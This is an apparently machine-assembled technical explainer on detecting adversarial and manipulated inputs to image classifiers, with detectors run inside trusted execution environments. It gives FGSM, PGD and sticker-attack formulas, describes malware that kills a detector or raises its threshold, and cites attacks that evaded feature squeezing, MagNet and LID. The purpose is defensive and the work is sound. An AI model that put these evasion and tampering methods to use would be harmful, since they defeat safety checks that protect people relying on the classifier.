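# Detecting adversarial and manipulated inputs to machine-learning models inside trusted execution environments

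## What counts as a manipulated input, and what does a trusted execution environment protect?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph. Someone who wants the wrong label can break into the machine and change the program, or can alter the input. A detector is a second program that looks for altered inputs. It computes a score for each input and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. An enclave is a protected program or memory region inside a TEE. Engineers can run a detector in an enclave so that an intruder elsewhere on the machine cannot tamper with it.

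The two mechanisms work against different attackers. A roadside camera that films traffic signs at 30 frames a second can illustrate the difference. Light falls on an image sensor, driver software copies each frame into memory, and a neural network labels the sign in it, for example as a stop sign or a speed limit. The label then goes to any system that depends on it, such as one that warns approaching vehicles.

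### Four ways to deceive the camera

In a digital perturbation, the attacker changes the frame after the sensor has captured it, rather than changing the road sign itself. The attacker shifts many pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see.

In a physical alteration, the attacker changes the scene by putting stickers on a traffic sign or fixing an adversarial patch next to it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision model err whenever it appears in view. The attacker needs no access to the camera. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) lists altered traffic signs, spoofed sensor readings and falsified industrial signals among the ways to provoke unsafe decisions in autonomous systems.

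A presentation attack puts a false object in front of a genuine sensor. The term comes from biometrics, where an impostor typically shows a printed photograph or a mask to a face-recognition camera. At the roadside, the object could be a cardboard stop sign on a pole, or a screen displaying one. The boundary with physical alteration is blurry, but one difference matters for detection. A network that reads "stop" off the cardboard sign has classified the image correctly, even though there is no real stop sign on the road, so a detector that looks for evidence of misclassification may find nothing odd.

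An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the path behind it. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification of November 2024, defines the biometric version as replacing the sample from the capture device with another one before the system extracts features (text from iTeh Standards, *Biometric data injection attack detection*). In the presentation *Injection attack*, the specification's editor, Carta (2025), divides the methods into two kinds. The attacker can install a fake camera, such as software that the system treats as a real device, or intercept genuine images on their way from a real camera and swap them. On the roadside device, malware in the driver could replay genuine footage of an empty road from the day before.

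Carta also explains that attackers use injection because showing a deepfake to a camera on a screen lowers image quality, and current systems easily detect screens. Carta's slides cite a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024, but the figure comes from iProov, which sells defences against them, so it is weak evidence of how common the attacks are. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only presentation attacks. ISO's planned international counterpart for injection, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft and should be published in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

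These categories overlap because "perturbation" describes what the attacker changed and "injection" describes where the change entered. An attacker who can write a slightly perturbed frame into the camera's memory could probably write an entirely different frame instead. Small perturbations therefore matter most when the attacker is constrained, either because a person reviews the footage and must not notice the change, or because the attacker can submit image files to a service but cannot reach the machine that runs it.

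### The formal definition and two standard attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term evasion attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for any change to a deployed model's input that alters the prediction. The altered input is an adversarial example. Write *x* for the original image as a list of pixel values, *y* for its correct label and *f* for the classifier. Then an adversarial example is an image

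x′ = x + d, with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The added pattern *d* is the perturbation. ‖d‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the bound lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label *t*, the last condition becomes f(x′) = t. The bound is a rough stand-in for "a person would not notice". It does not work at all for a sticker, which changes a small area by a large amount, so the natural limit there is on the size of the area.

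To find a suitable *d*, an attacker can use the same mathematics that trains the network. Training relies on a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with parameters θ does worse on image *x* with label *y*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to make the loss grow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the full permitted size:

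d = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The best-known demonstration in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph. It used an ε, the maximum change to any pixel value, of 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record after the network rescales it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small steps work because networks behave in a nearly linear way. A linear unit multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude *m*, the sum rises by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and an illustrative *m* of 0.01, the sum rises by about 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. They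 tested this on a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. From the current image xₜ, the attacker computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is a small step size and Π, the projection, moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. Because each pass recomputes the gradient at the new position, PGD can follow a curved loss where FGSM goes straight. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses lay close together. They took this as evidence that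 other attacks which use only gradients would not do much better. They then trained networks on PGD's own output. Their best network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, still classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks in their tests. Results like that one are part of the reason for building detectors: if the classifier cannot resist every altered input, a separate check might at least notice some of them.

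Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the network's parameters. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge white-box. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection, because adversarial examples transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same altered image. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, alter an image to fool it, and try that image on the real camera.

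### What the hardware does

*Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) defines a TEE as an environment that uses hardware to give some assurance that outsiders cannot read its data or change its data or code. It assumes an attacker who controls the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines.

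The basic protection a TEE provides is isolation. TrustZone, the TEE on Arm processors, divides the system into a secure world and a normal world. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances. When the chip starts, code in the secure world marks regions of memory and peripherals as secure, and the hardware then blocks normal-world code from accessing them. Normal-world code can call into the secure world only at designated entry points, so it cannot jump into the middle of a routine to skip a check.

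Some designs also encrypt the enclave's memory, which protects it from someone who reads the memory chips directly. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) compares the main designs and lists memory encryption for Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP but not for TrustZone.

Remote attestation lets a distant party, the verifier, check which program is running in an enclave, which isolation alone does not. When the platform loads code into the enclave, it computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the hardware returns a report containing the measurement and the nonce, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier then checks that the signature is valid, that the measurement matches a trusted reference, and that the nonce is fresh, which rules out a replay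 of an old report (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). The enclave can also put its own public key in the report, so the verifier knows that later messages under that key come from the enclave it has just checked (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*).

A matching hash identifies code, but it is useful evidence only if somebody has audited the source and can reproduce the hash from it. The hash also describes the enclave only at launch. If the camera's detector reads its threshold from a file after starting, the hash does not cover it, and the designer has to put the value into the measured image or make the enclave verify the file. Some platforms offer more room for measuring such values than others. SGX and SEV-SNP report a single measurement, according to *They don't care about this* (2026), whereas Intel's TDX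 has five measurement registers, four of which software can update while the system runs.

The designs differ most in how much they enclose. SGX protects part of one program, which keeps the trusted code small but requires developers to adapt their software. Confidential virtual machines such as TDX and SEV-SNP enclose a whole guest operating system. In *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, Li (2026) had high-school students with no TEE experience run unmodified research code in these virtual machines, mostly with success.

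| Design | What it encloses | How it protects memory | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone on phones | A secure world beside the main operating system | Access control, no encryption | None built in; schemes vary by vendor |
| TrustZone on microcontrollers | Secure regions of memory and peripherals | Access control, no encryption | Secure-world software has to provide it |
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Access control and encryption | Yes, one measurement |
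| Confidential virtual machines (TDX, SEV-SNP) | A whole virtual machine | Access control and encryption, one key per machine | Yes, one measurement (SEV-SNP) or five registers (TDX) |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A stripped-down virtual machine beside a rented server | Isolation by Amazon's hypervisor | Yes, with the hypervisor's signature |
| GPU TEEs (NVIDIA) | A graphics processor joined to a confidential virtual machine | Access control; encrypted transfers; encrypted memory on some models | Yes, for the device and its firmware |

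Intel has withdrawn SGX from its personal-computer chips but keeps it on Xeon servers, as Michaud and colleagues recount. In Nitro, Amazon's hypervisor, not the processor, signs the measurements, as *MemTrust* (2026) points out, though the root of trust is hardware that AWS controls. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, a Nitro enclave has no storage or outside network connection, only a local link to the server beside it. Every frame would therefore reach the detector through that server, which the enclave is meant to guard against.

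GPU TEEs matter because large neural networks run on graphics processors. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the version on NVIDIA's H100, which needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. The H100 leaves data unencrypted in the memory inside its own package, on the assumption that hardly anyone will open the package and probe it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has its memory outside the package and does encrypt it, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

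TrustZone is the likely candidate for the roadside camera because cheap embedded chips have it, though its secure memory may be too small for the whole neural network. The server designs apply if the camera sends its frames to a data centre.

### Protected code and dishonest inputs

Suppose the camera's owner does all of this well. The classifier runs in an enclave, the measurement matches, and the enclave signs every label. Then somebody puts stickers on a stop sign. The approved code processes the frame exactly as intended but labels it "speed limit 80", and the enclave puts a valid signature on the wrong label.

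A TEE protects the code that examines an input but does not ensure that the input is free of manipulation. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) write that "perfectly protected weights can still be fooled by an adversarial image", and they treat model integrity, correct execution and robustness to adversarial inputs as independent goals. Bicakci makes a similar distinction for attestation, which can show that the right model processed the submitted document but not that the model evaluated it well.

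Oesch and colleagues classify attackers by their access, which shows where detectors and TEEs each apply. The person with the stickers has only input access, so they can choose what the camera sees and perhaps watch how the system responds. A detector may help against this attacker, but a TEE does not. A TEE's isolation addresses an attacker with software control, who has taken over the operating system or a driver. Two further profiles cover attackers who physically hold the device or take it to a laboratory, and protection against them depends heavily on the particular chip.

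Putting a detector in an enclave is useful because one attacker can have both kinds of access. Kiri and colleagues warn that malware on a small device can take over the entire software stack and produce spoofed results. Such malware could easily defeat an ordinary detector on the camera. It can kill the detector's process or change the detector's output from "manipulated" to "clean". It can also find the threshold in memory and raise it from, say, 0.8 to 1.1, so that the detector keeps running but never flags anything, because its scores only range from 0 to 1.

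An enclave blocks the change to the threshold if the measurement covers the threshold. It also lets the recipient detect a forged verdict, provided that the enclave signs its verdicts with a key that never leaves it and the recipient checks the signature. But it cannot keep the detector running. Michaud and colleagues put denial of service outside what any TEE can prevent, since whoever controls the operating system can stop the machine. The owner can make such a stoppage noticeable with gated detection, in which the warning system accepts a label only together with a fresh signed verdict for the same frame, so stopping the detector also stops the labels. In passive detection, the label goes out at once and an alarm may follow later, so an attacker can stop the detector unnoticed unless somebody is watching for the missing reports.

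Malware that could disable an ordinary detector can also inject frames, so unless the enclave reads the sensor directly, it may run an uncompromised detector on a fabricated image.

Running a detector inside a TEE also creates a security risk, because the detector processes data that an attacker may have prepared and the TEE does not protect against bugs in the code it contains. Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Trust Is Insecure*, examined 241 open-source projects that use SGX or TrustZone. Of these, 12% were meant to protect AI models, and 25.3% of all the projects had insecure code, with faults that included missing input validation. For example, an image decoder that fails to check the size of a frame could expose an enclave's secrets to an attacker. Kiri and colleagues argue for this reason against placing inference code in the secure world of a microcontroller, where a compromise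 could spread to the device's keys and update mechanism. The objection applies equally to detectors and classifiers, and it favours small detectors that do little parsing.

### False alarms at 30 frames a second

The true positive rate is the share of manipulated inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so neither rate alone is a good measure of how well the detector works.

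The camera produces 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. If all of them are ordinary, a false positive rate of 1% means 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds.

The rarer attacks are, the less likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose someone holds up a false sign for ten seconds once a day, which gives 300 manipulated frames. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% flags 270 of them. If it also flags 1% of the day's other 2,591,700 frames, it raises 25,917 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 97 is real. NIST lists keeping both false positives and false negatives low as one of the specific difficulties of using machine learning to detect anomalies.

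An obvious remedy is to raise the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. However, errors on successive frames are correlated. A detector that wrongly flags a frame because of glare on a wet sign will probably flag the next one too, a thirtieth of a second later. If errors were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about once in a million frames, or roughly once every nine hours on this camera. False alarms will be more frequent than that, and measuring how much more requires footage from the actual site.

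Without such grouping, limiting the camera to one false alarm a day would require a false positive rate of about 0.00004%. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the detector on about 7.8 million ordinary frames, or three full days of footage, without a single false alarm. Because neighbouring frames are so alike, the test would need even more footage than that.

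## How do detectors recognise small digital perturbations?

A detector needs indirect evidence of tampering because it has no original image to compare against. Researchers have mostly used four kinds: whether the classifier's answer stays the same after a slight change to the image, how closely another network can reconstruct the image, whether the classifier's internal activations resemble those for ordinary images, and whether a separately trained classifier gives the same answer.

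Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2021. The tests used standard sets of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied. Besides FGSM, the attacks included the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point, and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the label changes. The strongest was usually the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which uses an optimiser to find a very small perturbation that still causes an error. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker in these tests knew the classifier but did not try to fool the detector.

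### Small changes to the image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, remove some detail from an image and check whether the classifier's output changes. The output is a list of probabilities, one per label, that add up to 1. The detector runs the classifier on the original image *x* and on a "squeezed" copy, then adds up the differences between the two lists:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁,

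where *g* is the classifier's output. This L1 distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if each puts all its probability on a different label.

One way to squeeze an image is to reduce its colour depth. An ordinary image stores each colour of a pixel at one of 256 levels. With 5 bits instead of 8, only 32 levels remain, and a shift of one or two of the old levels usually vanishes in the rounding. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes. Non-local smoothing averages patches of the image that look alike. A small perturbation depends on many pixel values changing together in a particular pattern. Squeezing damages that pattern, but a genuine stop sign is still easy to recognise with 32 levels of each colour.

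Suppose the roadside camera's classifier has only three labels, in the order stop, speed limit and give way. For a perturbed frame of a stop sign and for its smoothed copy, the outputs are

g(x) = (0.05, 0.92, 0.03)

g(x_squeezed) = (0.81, 0.14, 0.05).

The distance is 0.76 + 0.78 + 0.02 = 1.56. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.1402 for CIFAR-10, so a detector with that threshold would flag the frame. An ordinary frame's scores might change from (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.84, 0.11, 0.05), a distance of 0.12, and that frame would pass.

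Different squeezers undo different attacks, so the detector applies several and keeps the largest distance. If reducing the perturbed frame's colour depth changed the output only to (0.12, 0.85, 0.03), a distance of 0.14, the detector would still catch the perturbation from the smoothed copy's larger distance. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, choosing a distance that no more than 5% of them exceeded.

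Across eleven attacks, the best combinations of squeezers caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. The ImageNet false positive rate exceeded the 5% target because a threshold set on one sample of a few hundred images does not fit the next sample exactly. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 4.9% means about three false alarms every two seconds. When Xu and colleagues tried a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate fell to 1.28%, but the detector caught only 62% of the successful adversarial examples.

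Feature squeezing did worst against FGSM, the oldest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 98% of the CW examples but only 21% of the FGSM examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's larger perturbations survive the squeezing. If the model then gives the same wrong label before and after squeezing, its two outputs agree and the score stays near 0. Consistent with this, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks with stronger settings produced images that passed the detector and still showed little visible distortion.

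### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, train one on ordinary images only. They assume that ordinary images occupy a small region in the space of all possible images, and that the autoencoder learns to reproduce only this region. An adversarial example lies outside it, so the rebuilt copy should be less faithful. The score is the reconstruction error

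E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ,

where ae(x) is the rebuilt image and *p* is 1 or 2, depending on whether the detector adds up absolute or squared differences. For MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector flagged at most 0.1% of a separate set of ordinary images.

A very small perturbation barely raises this error. For such cases MagNet has another check, which compares the classifier's output *P* on the image with its output *Q* on the rebuilt copy. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

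JSD(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with D(P‖M) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i)/M(i)),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. A very confident classifier can put nearly all its probability on the same label both times, and the divergence then almost disappears. MagNet therefore divides the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before converting them to probabilities, which brings out the differences among the less likely labels.

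Images that pass both checks go to the classifier in their rebuilt form, which may no longer contain the perturbation. Meng and Chen count an attack as defeated if a detector flags it or if the classifier labels the rebuilt image correctly, so their figures are not detection rates. By this measure, MagNet defeated more than 99% of adversarial examples in nine of ten tests on MNIST, and between 76% and 100% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. When Xu and colleagues compared detection alone at equal false positive rates, MagNet detected more successful attacks than feature squeezing on MNIST (96% against 79%) and fewer on CIFAR-10 (50% against 62%).

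### Activations inside the classifier

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers called activations. In later layers, images with the same label tend to have similar activations, even if their pixels are very different. Several detectors therefore check whether an image's activations resemble those of other images with the label it received.

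Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measure how crowded an image's surroundings are. They take its activations φ(x) in the last hidden layer and compare them with those of every training image xᵢ that has the predicted label:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

A nearby training image adds almost 1 to this kernel density, and a distant one adds almost 0. The parameter σ determines how close an image must be to count as near. If a perturbed stop sign is labelled "speed limit", its activations have probably moved towards those of real speed-limit signs without quite reaching them. The density is then low, so the detector flags the image.

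Some adversarial examples get close enough to the wrong group for their density to look normal. To catch these, Feinman and colleagues run the network 50 times, each time switching off a random selection of its units (dropout). If the outputs vary a lot, the classifier's answer is uncertain. They then combine the density and uncertainty scores using logistic regression, a simple formula that learns how much weight to give each score.

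The combination reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST. AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 50% is no better than guessing. AUC tends to make detectors look better than they are in practice, because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. For example, feature squeezing had an AUC of 95.7% on CIFAR-10 but missed 38% of attacks when its false positive rate was 1.28%.

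Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, show that two points can have the same density although their neighbours are arranged quite differently. Their own measure, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), describes how quickly neighbours accumulate as the distance grows. If rᵢ is the distance to the *i*-th nearest of *k* neighbours, the estimate is

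LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ) ]⁻¹.

The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality is higher when an input's nearest neighbours are at similar distances from it. It is about 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 26 for distances of 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4. Adversarial examples should have high values because a perturbation can push an image in thousands of directions, most of which ordinary images never take. The perturbed image ends up between several groups of ordinary images, with neighbours from more than one of them.

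The LID detector estimates an input's local intrinsic dimensionality from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 ordinary images. It repeats the estimate at every layer, and a logistic regression trained on ordinary, noisy and adversarial images combines the results. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUC of 98.9% against a CW-type optimisation attack, compared with 93.8% for density and dropout together.

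Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replace the stored images with a summary. For each layer they compute the mean activations μ_c of each class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how ordinary images vary around those means. The score is

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) stands for the image's activations. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign, so a low value is suspicious. Plain distance treats all directions alike. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary images vary widely and more to those in which they hardly vary, so that even a short move in an unusual direction stands out.

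The summary saves a lot of memory. For a network with 512 activations in its last hidden layer, ten classes and 50,000 training images, kernel density needs about 102 MB of stored activations at four bytes per number, while the ten means and the covariance matrix take up about 1.1 MB. However, the method needs extra computation. Before computing the final score, Lee and colleagues change the image slightly in the direction that raises M, which better separates ordinary and abnormal images. This step requires a gradient, which software built only to run networks may be unable to compute. With a ResNet network on CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUC of 95.8% against CW, compared with 82.2% for LID.

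*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adapts an idea from software testing, where programmers insert checks for invariants, conditions that should always hold. NIC learns two kinds of invariant from ordinary images alone. One kind, the value invariant, describes the normal range of activations in one layer. NIC learns it with a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around examples of a single kind.

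A provenance invariant describes how the activations in one layer normally relate to those in the next. NIC attaches a small output layer to each layer of the network and trains it to predict the label from that layer's activations. It then learns which pairs of predictions from neighbouring layers are normal. In an example from the paper, a change from "bat" in an early layer to "bird" in the next is plausible because both animals have wings, but a change from "dog" to "bird" would be suspicious. A final one-class model combines the results from all layers to determine whether the input is adversarial.

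The two invariants complement each other because attacks that change many pixels slightly mostly disturb the values in the first few layers, while attacks that change a few pixels a lot tend to break the normal sequence between layers. Together the invariants caught every gradient-based attack on MNIST and more than 90% of those on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of up to 4.2%. On ImageNet, detection rates were still mostly above 90%, but NIC wrongly flagged 7.2% to 14.6% of ordinary images.

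### A second classifier

Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, train a second classifier with the same structure as the original. It works on a wavelet version of the image, which separates coarse from fine detail and mixes the parts back together at a lower resolution. Their detector, SID, subtracts the two outputs label by label:

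S(x) = (f₁(x) − g₁(x), …, f_K(x) − g_K(x)),

where *f* is the original classifier, *g* the second one and *K* the number of labels. A small network with two layers turns this list of differences into a verdict.

Feature squeezing compares two outputs from the same network, whereas SID compares the original network's output with that of a second network trained on wavelets. SID relies on the shape of the boundary between labels, which is mostly flat near ordinary images but curves sharply in a few directions. Attacks tend to cross the boundary at the curved parts because that takes the smallest change. Networks trained on the same kind of input develop similar curves, but the wavelet network should develop different ones, so it tends to agree with the original about ordinary images and disagree about adversarial ones.

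On CIFAR-10, SID's AUC against CW was 96.6% with the ResNet network and 95.6% with the VGG network, while the Mahalanobis method's fell from 94.2% with ResNet to 78.8% with VGG. FGSM was again the exception. Against it, with VGG, SID reached only 84.9%, compared with 99.8% for the Mahalanobis method.

### What each method needs inside an enclave

| Method | Extra computation per image | What the enclave stores besides the classifier | Needs internal activations? | Needs adversarial examples for training? |
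|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | One run of the classifier per squeezer, two or three in the best versions | Squeezer settings and a threshold | No | No |
| MagNet, reconstruction error | One run of an autoencoder | Autoencoder and a threshold | No | No |
| MagNet, changed output | One run of an autoencoder and one of the classifier | Autoencoder and a threshold | No, only the final raw scores | No |
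| Kernel density | Distances to all training images with the predicted label | Activations of the whole training set | Last hidden layer | Yes, to weight the scores |
| Dropout uncertainty | 50 runs of the classifier | Almost nothing | No, but has to switch off units inside the network | Yes, to weight the scores |
| LID | Distances to 100 ordinary images at every layer | Activations of those images | All layers | Yes |
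| Mahalanobis distance | A gradient and a further partial run for each layer used | Class means and a covariance matrix per layer | Several layers | Yes, to weight the layers |
| NIC | Small models at every layer | Those models | All layers | No |
| SID | One run of a second classifier and a small detector | A second network about as large as the first | No | Yes |

Feature squeezing needs hardly any storage, but with three squeezers the camera's classifier has to run 120 times a second instead of 30. Dropout uncertainty would add 1,500 runs a second, which rules it out on a cheap embedded chip.

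The reconstruction-error check is the only method in the table that does not involve the classifier. It can also be very small. One of Meng and Chen's MNIST autoencoders has just 142 parameters, calculated from the layer sizes they list. However, they tested only on tiny images. When Ma, Liu and colleagues compared NIC with other detectors, they used MagNet for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but a different denoising network for ImageNet, citing an argument that MagNet does not scale to large images.

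Methods that read activations work best if the classifier runs in the enclave too. Otherwise the activations come from the normal world, where malware can falsify them. The enclave would also have to receive a lot of data. One layer in the networks that Ma, Liu and colleagues tested has 802,816 units, which at four bytes each comes to 3.2 MB per frame, or 96 MB a second for the camera. NIC added only 3–9% to the running time on small networks and 18–28% on ImageNet, but these measurements were from servers with several graphics cards and no enclave.

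### Results on unfamiliar attacks and networks

Operators rarely know which attack to expect, so a useful test of a detector includes attacks it was not trained on. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which evaluates a detector that follows activity through the network, points out that training on a mixture of attacks and then testing on each of them does not meet this requirement.

Some older methods perform much worse on attacks they were not trained on. Lee and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM alone and tested them on other attacks. With ResNet on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, LID's AUC against BIM fell from 96.9% to 55.8%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of a detector that combined kernel density with the classifier's confidence fell from 82.3% to 16.2%. The Mahalanobis method declined less, but its AUC against DeepFool still fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

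An AUC far below 50% means that the detector ranks most adversarial examples as more normal than ordinary images. Ma, Li and colleagues reported an even more extreme case: a detector based on dropout uncertainty and trained on FGSM scored 2.65% against a version of BIM. That version runs for 50 steps and probably moves the image well past the decision boundary, where switching off units no longer changes the wrong answer. The detector had learned to associate attacks with high uncertainty, but these images had lower uncertainty than ordinary ones.

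Results also vary with the network. Against CW-type attacks on CIFAR-10, LID reached an AUC of 98.9% on its inventors' 12-layer network, 82.2% on the ResNet used by Lee and colleagues, and 73.7% on the VGG network used by Tian and colleagues. The attack settings also differed, so the network may not explain the whole gap, but the 98.9% result is clearly a poor predictor of LID's performance elsewhere.

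An attacker can evade some detectors without knowing about them. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, built adversarial examples against an undefended classifier, limiting the sum of all pixel changes rather than the largest one. These examples easily evaded MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective when the attacker had crafted the examples on a different network, as an attacker without access to the camera's own classifier would.

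A comparison from October 2026 suggests that older detectors still lose accuracy when the attacked network differs from the one used in training. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained detectors on attacks against one network, ResNet18, and tested them on other attacks, first against ResNet18 and then against a different network, FourierNet. The baselines include MD and FS, the usual abbreviations for Mahalanobis distance and feature squeezing. Against the CW attack, MD's accuracy fell from 71% on ResNet18 to 54% on FourierNet, and FS's fell from 90% to 73.5%.

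The two baselines failed in different ways on FourierNet. MD caught only 17% of the CW examples. FS caught 91%, but its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was only 67.4%. If half the test images were ordinary, FS wrongly flagged about 44% of them. This is probably because the new network's outputs react more strongly to squeezing, so a threshold chosen for the old network is too low. An engineer who updates the classifier in an enclave would therefore need to recalibrate the detector's threshold, even if the detector's code stays the same.

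The same paper's new detector did much better, with accuracies between 87% and 96% on FourierNet. However, its false positive rate, by the same calculation, ranged from about 3% to 19%, depending on the attack.

*FeatureLens* (2025) takes a simpler approach that could suit an enclave. It computes features of the image itself and passes them to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. When tested on attacks different from those it was trained on, it reached an average accuracy of 95.2% and an AUC of 99.4%. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Nearly one image in twenty was still misclassified, and the share of those errors that were false alarms can't be determined from the average.

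Recent work also extends detection to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on PGD alone and tested it on four other attacks across three datasets. The detector also worked on all four, and in most cases it performed best on AutoAttack. That is encouraging but not very surprising, since AutoAttack is a suite that includes refined versions of PGD.

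Nearly all of these results come from images, but methods that use only activations or outputs can in principle work on any kind of input. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies kernel density and dropout uncertainty to recordings of brain activity. Feature squeezing, however, needs a suitable way to simplify each kind of data. Xu and colleagues mention two candidates from earlier defences: lowering the sampling rate of audio, which helped against hidden voice commands, and correcting the spelling of messages before an abuse filter checks them.

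## How are stickers, patches and other physical alterations detected?

Someone who alters a road sign can change only its surface. They cannot directly set the pixel values in a camera's image of the sign, which also depend on distance, angle and light. Printing and the camera's sensor would destroy a change of one or two brightness levels, so a physical alteration has to be much stronger than a digital perturbation, and people can usually see it.

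Some detectors for small perturbations are less useful against stickers. A black sticker is still black after feature squeezing reduces the frame to 32 levels of each colour. But a sticker stays in one place, so a detector can search for that place, cover it, or check whether the model gives the same label in other frames and from other cameras.

### The altered stop sign

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers, arranged to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017).

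Their method, RP2, computes one pattern *d* that works across many photographs xᵢ of the sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. It minimises

λ‖M·d‖ₚ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), t).

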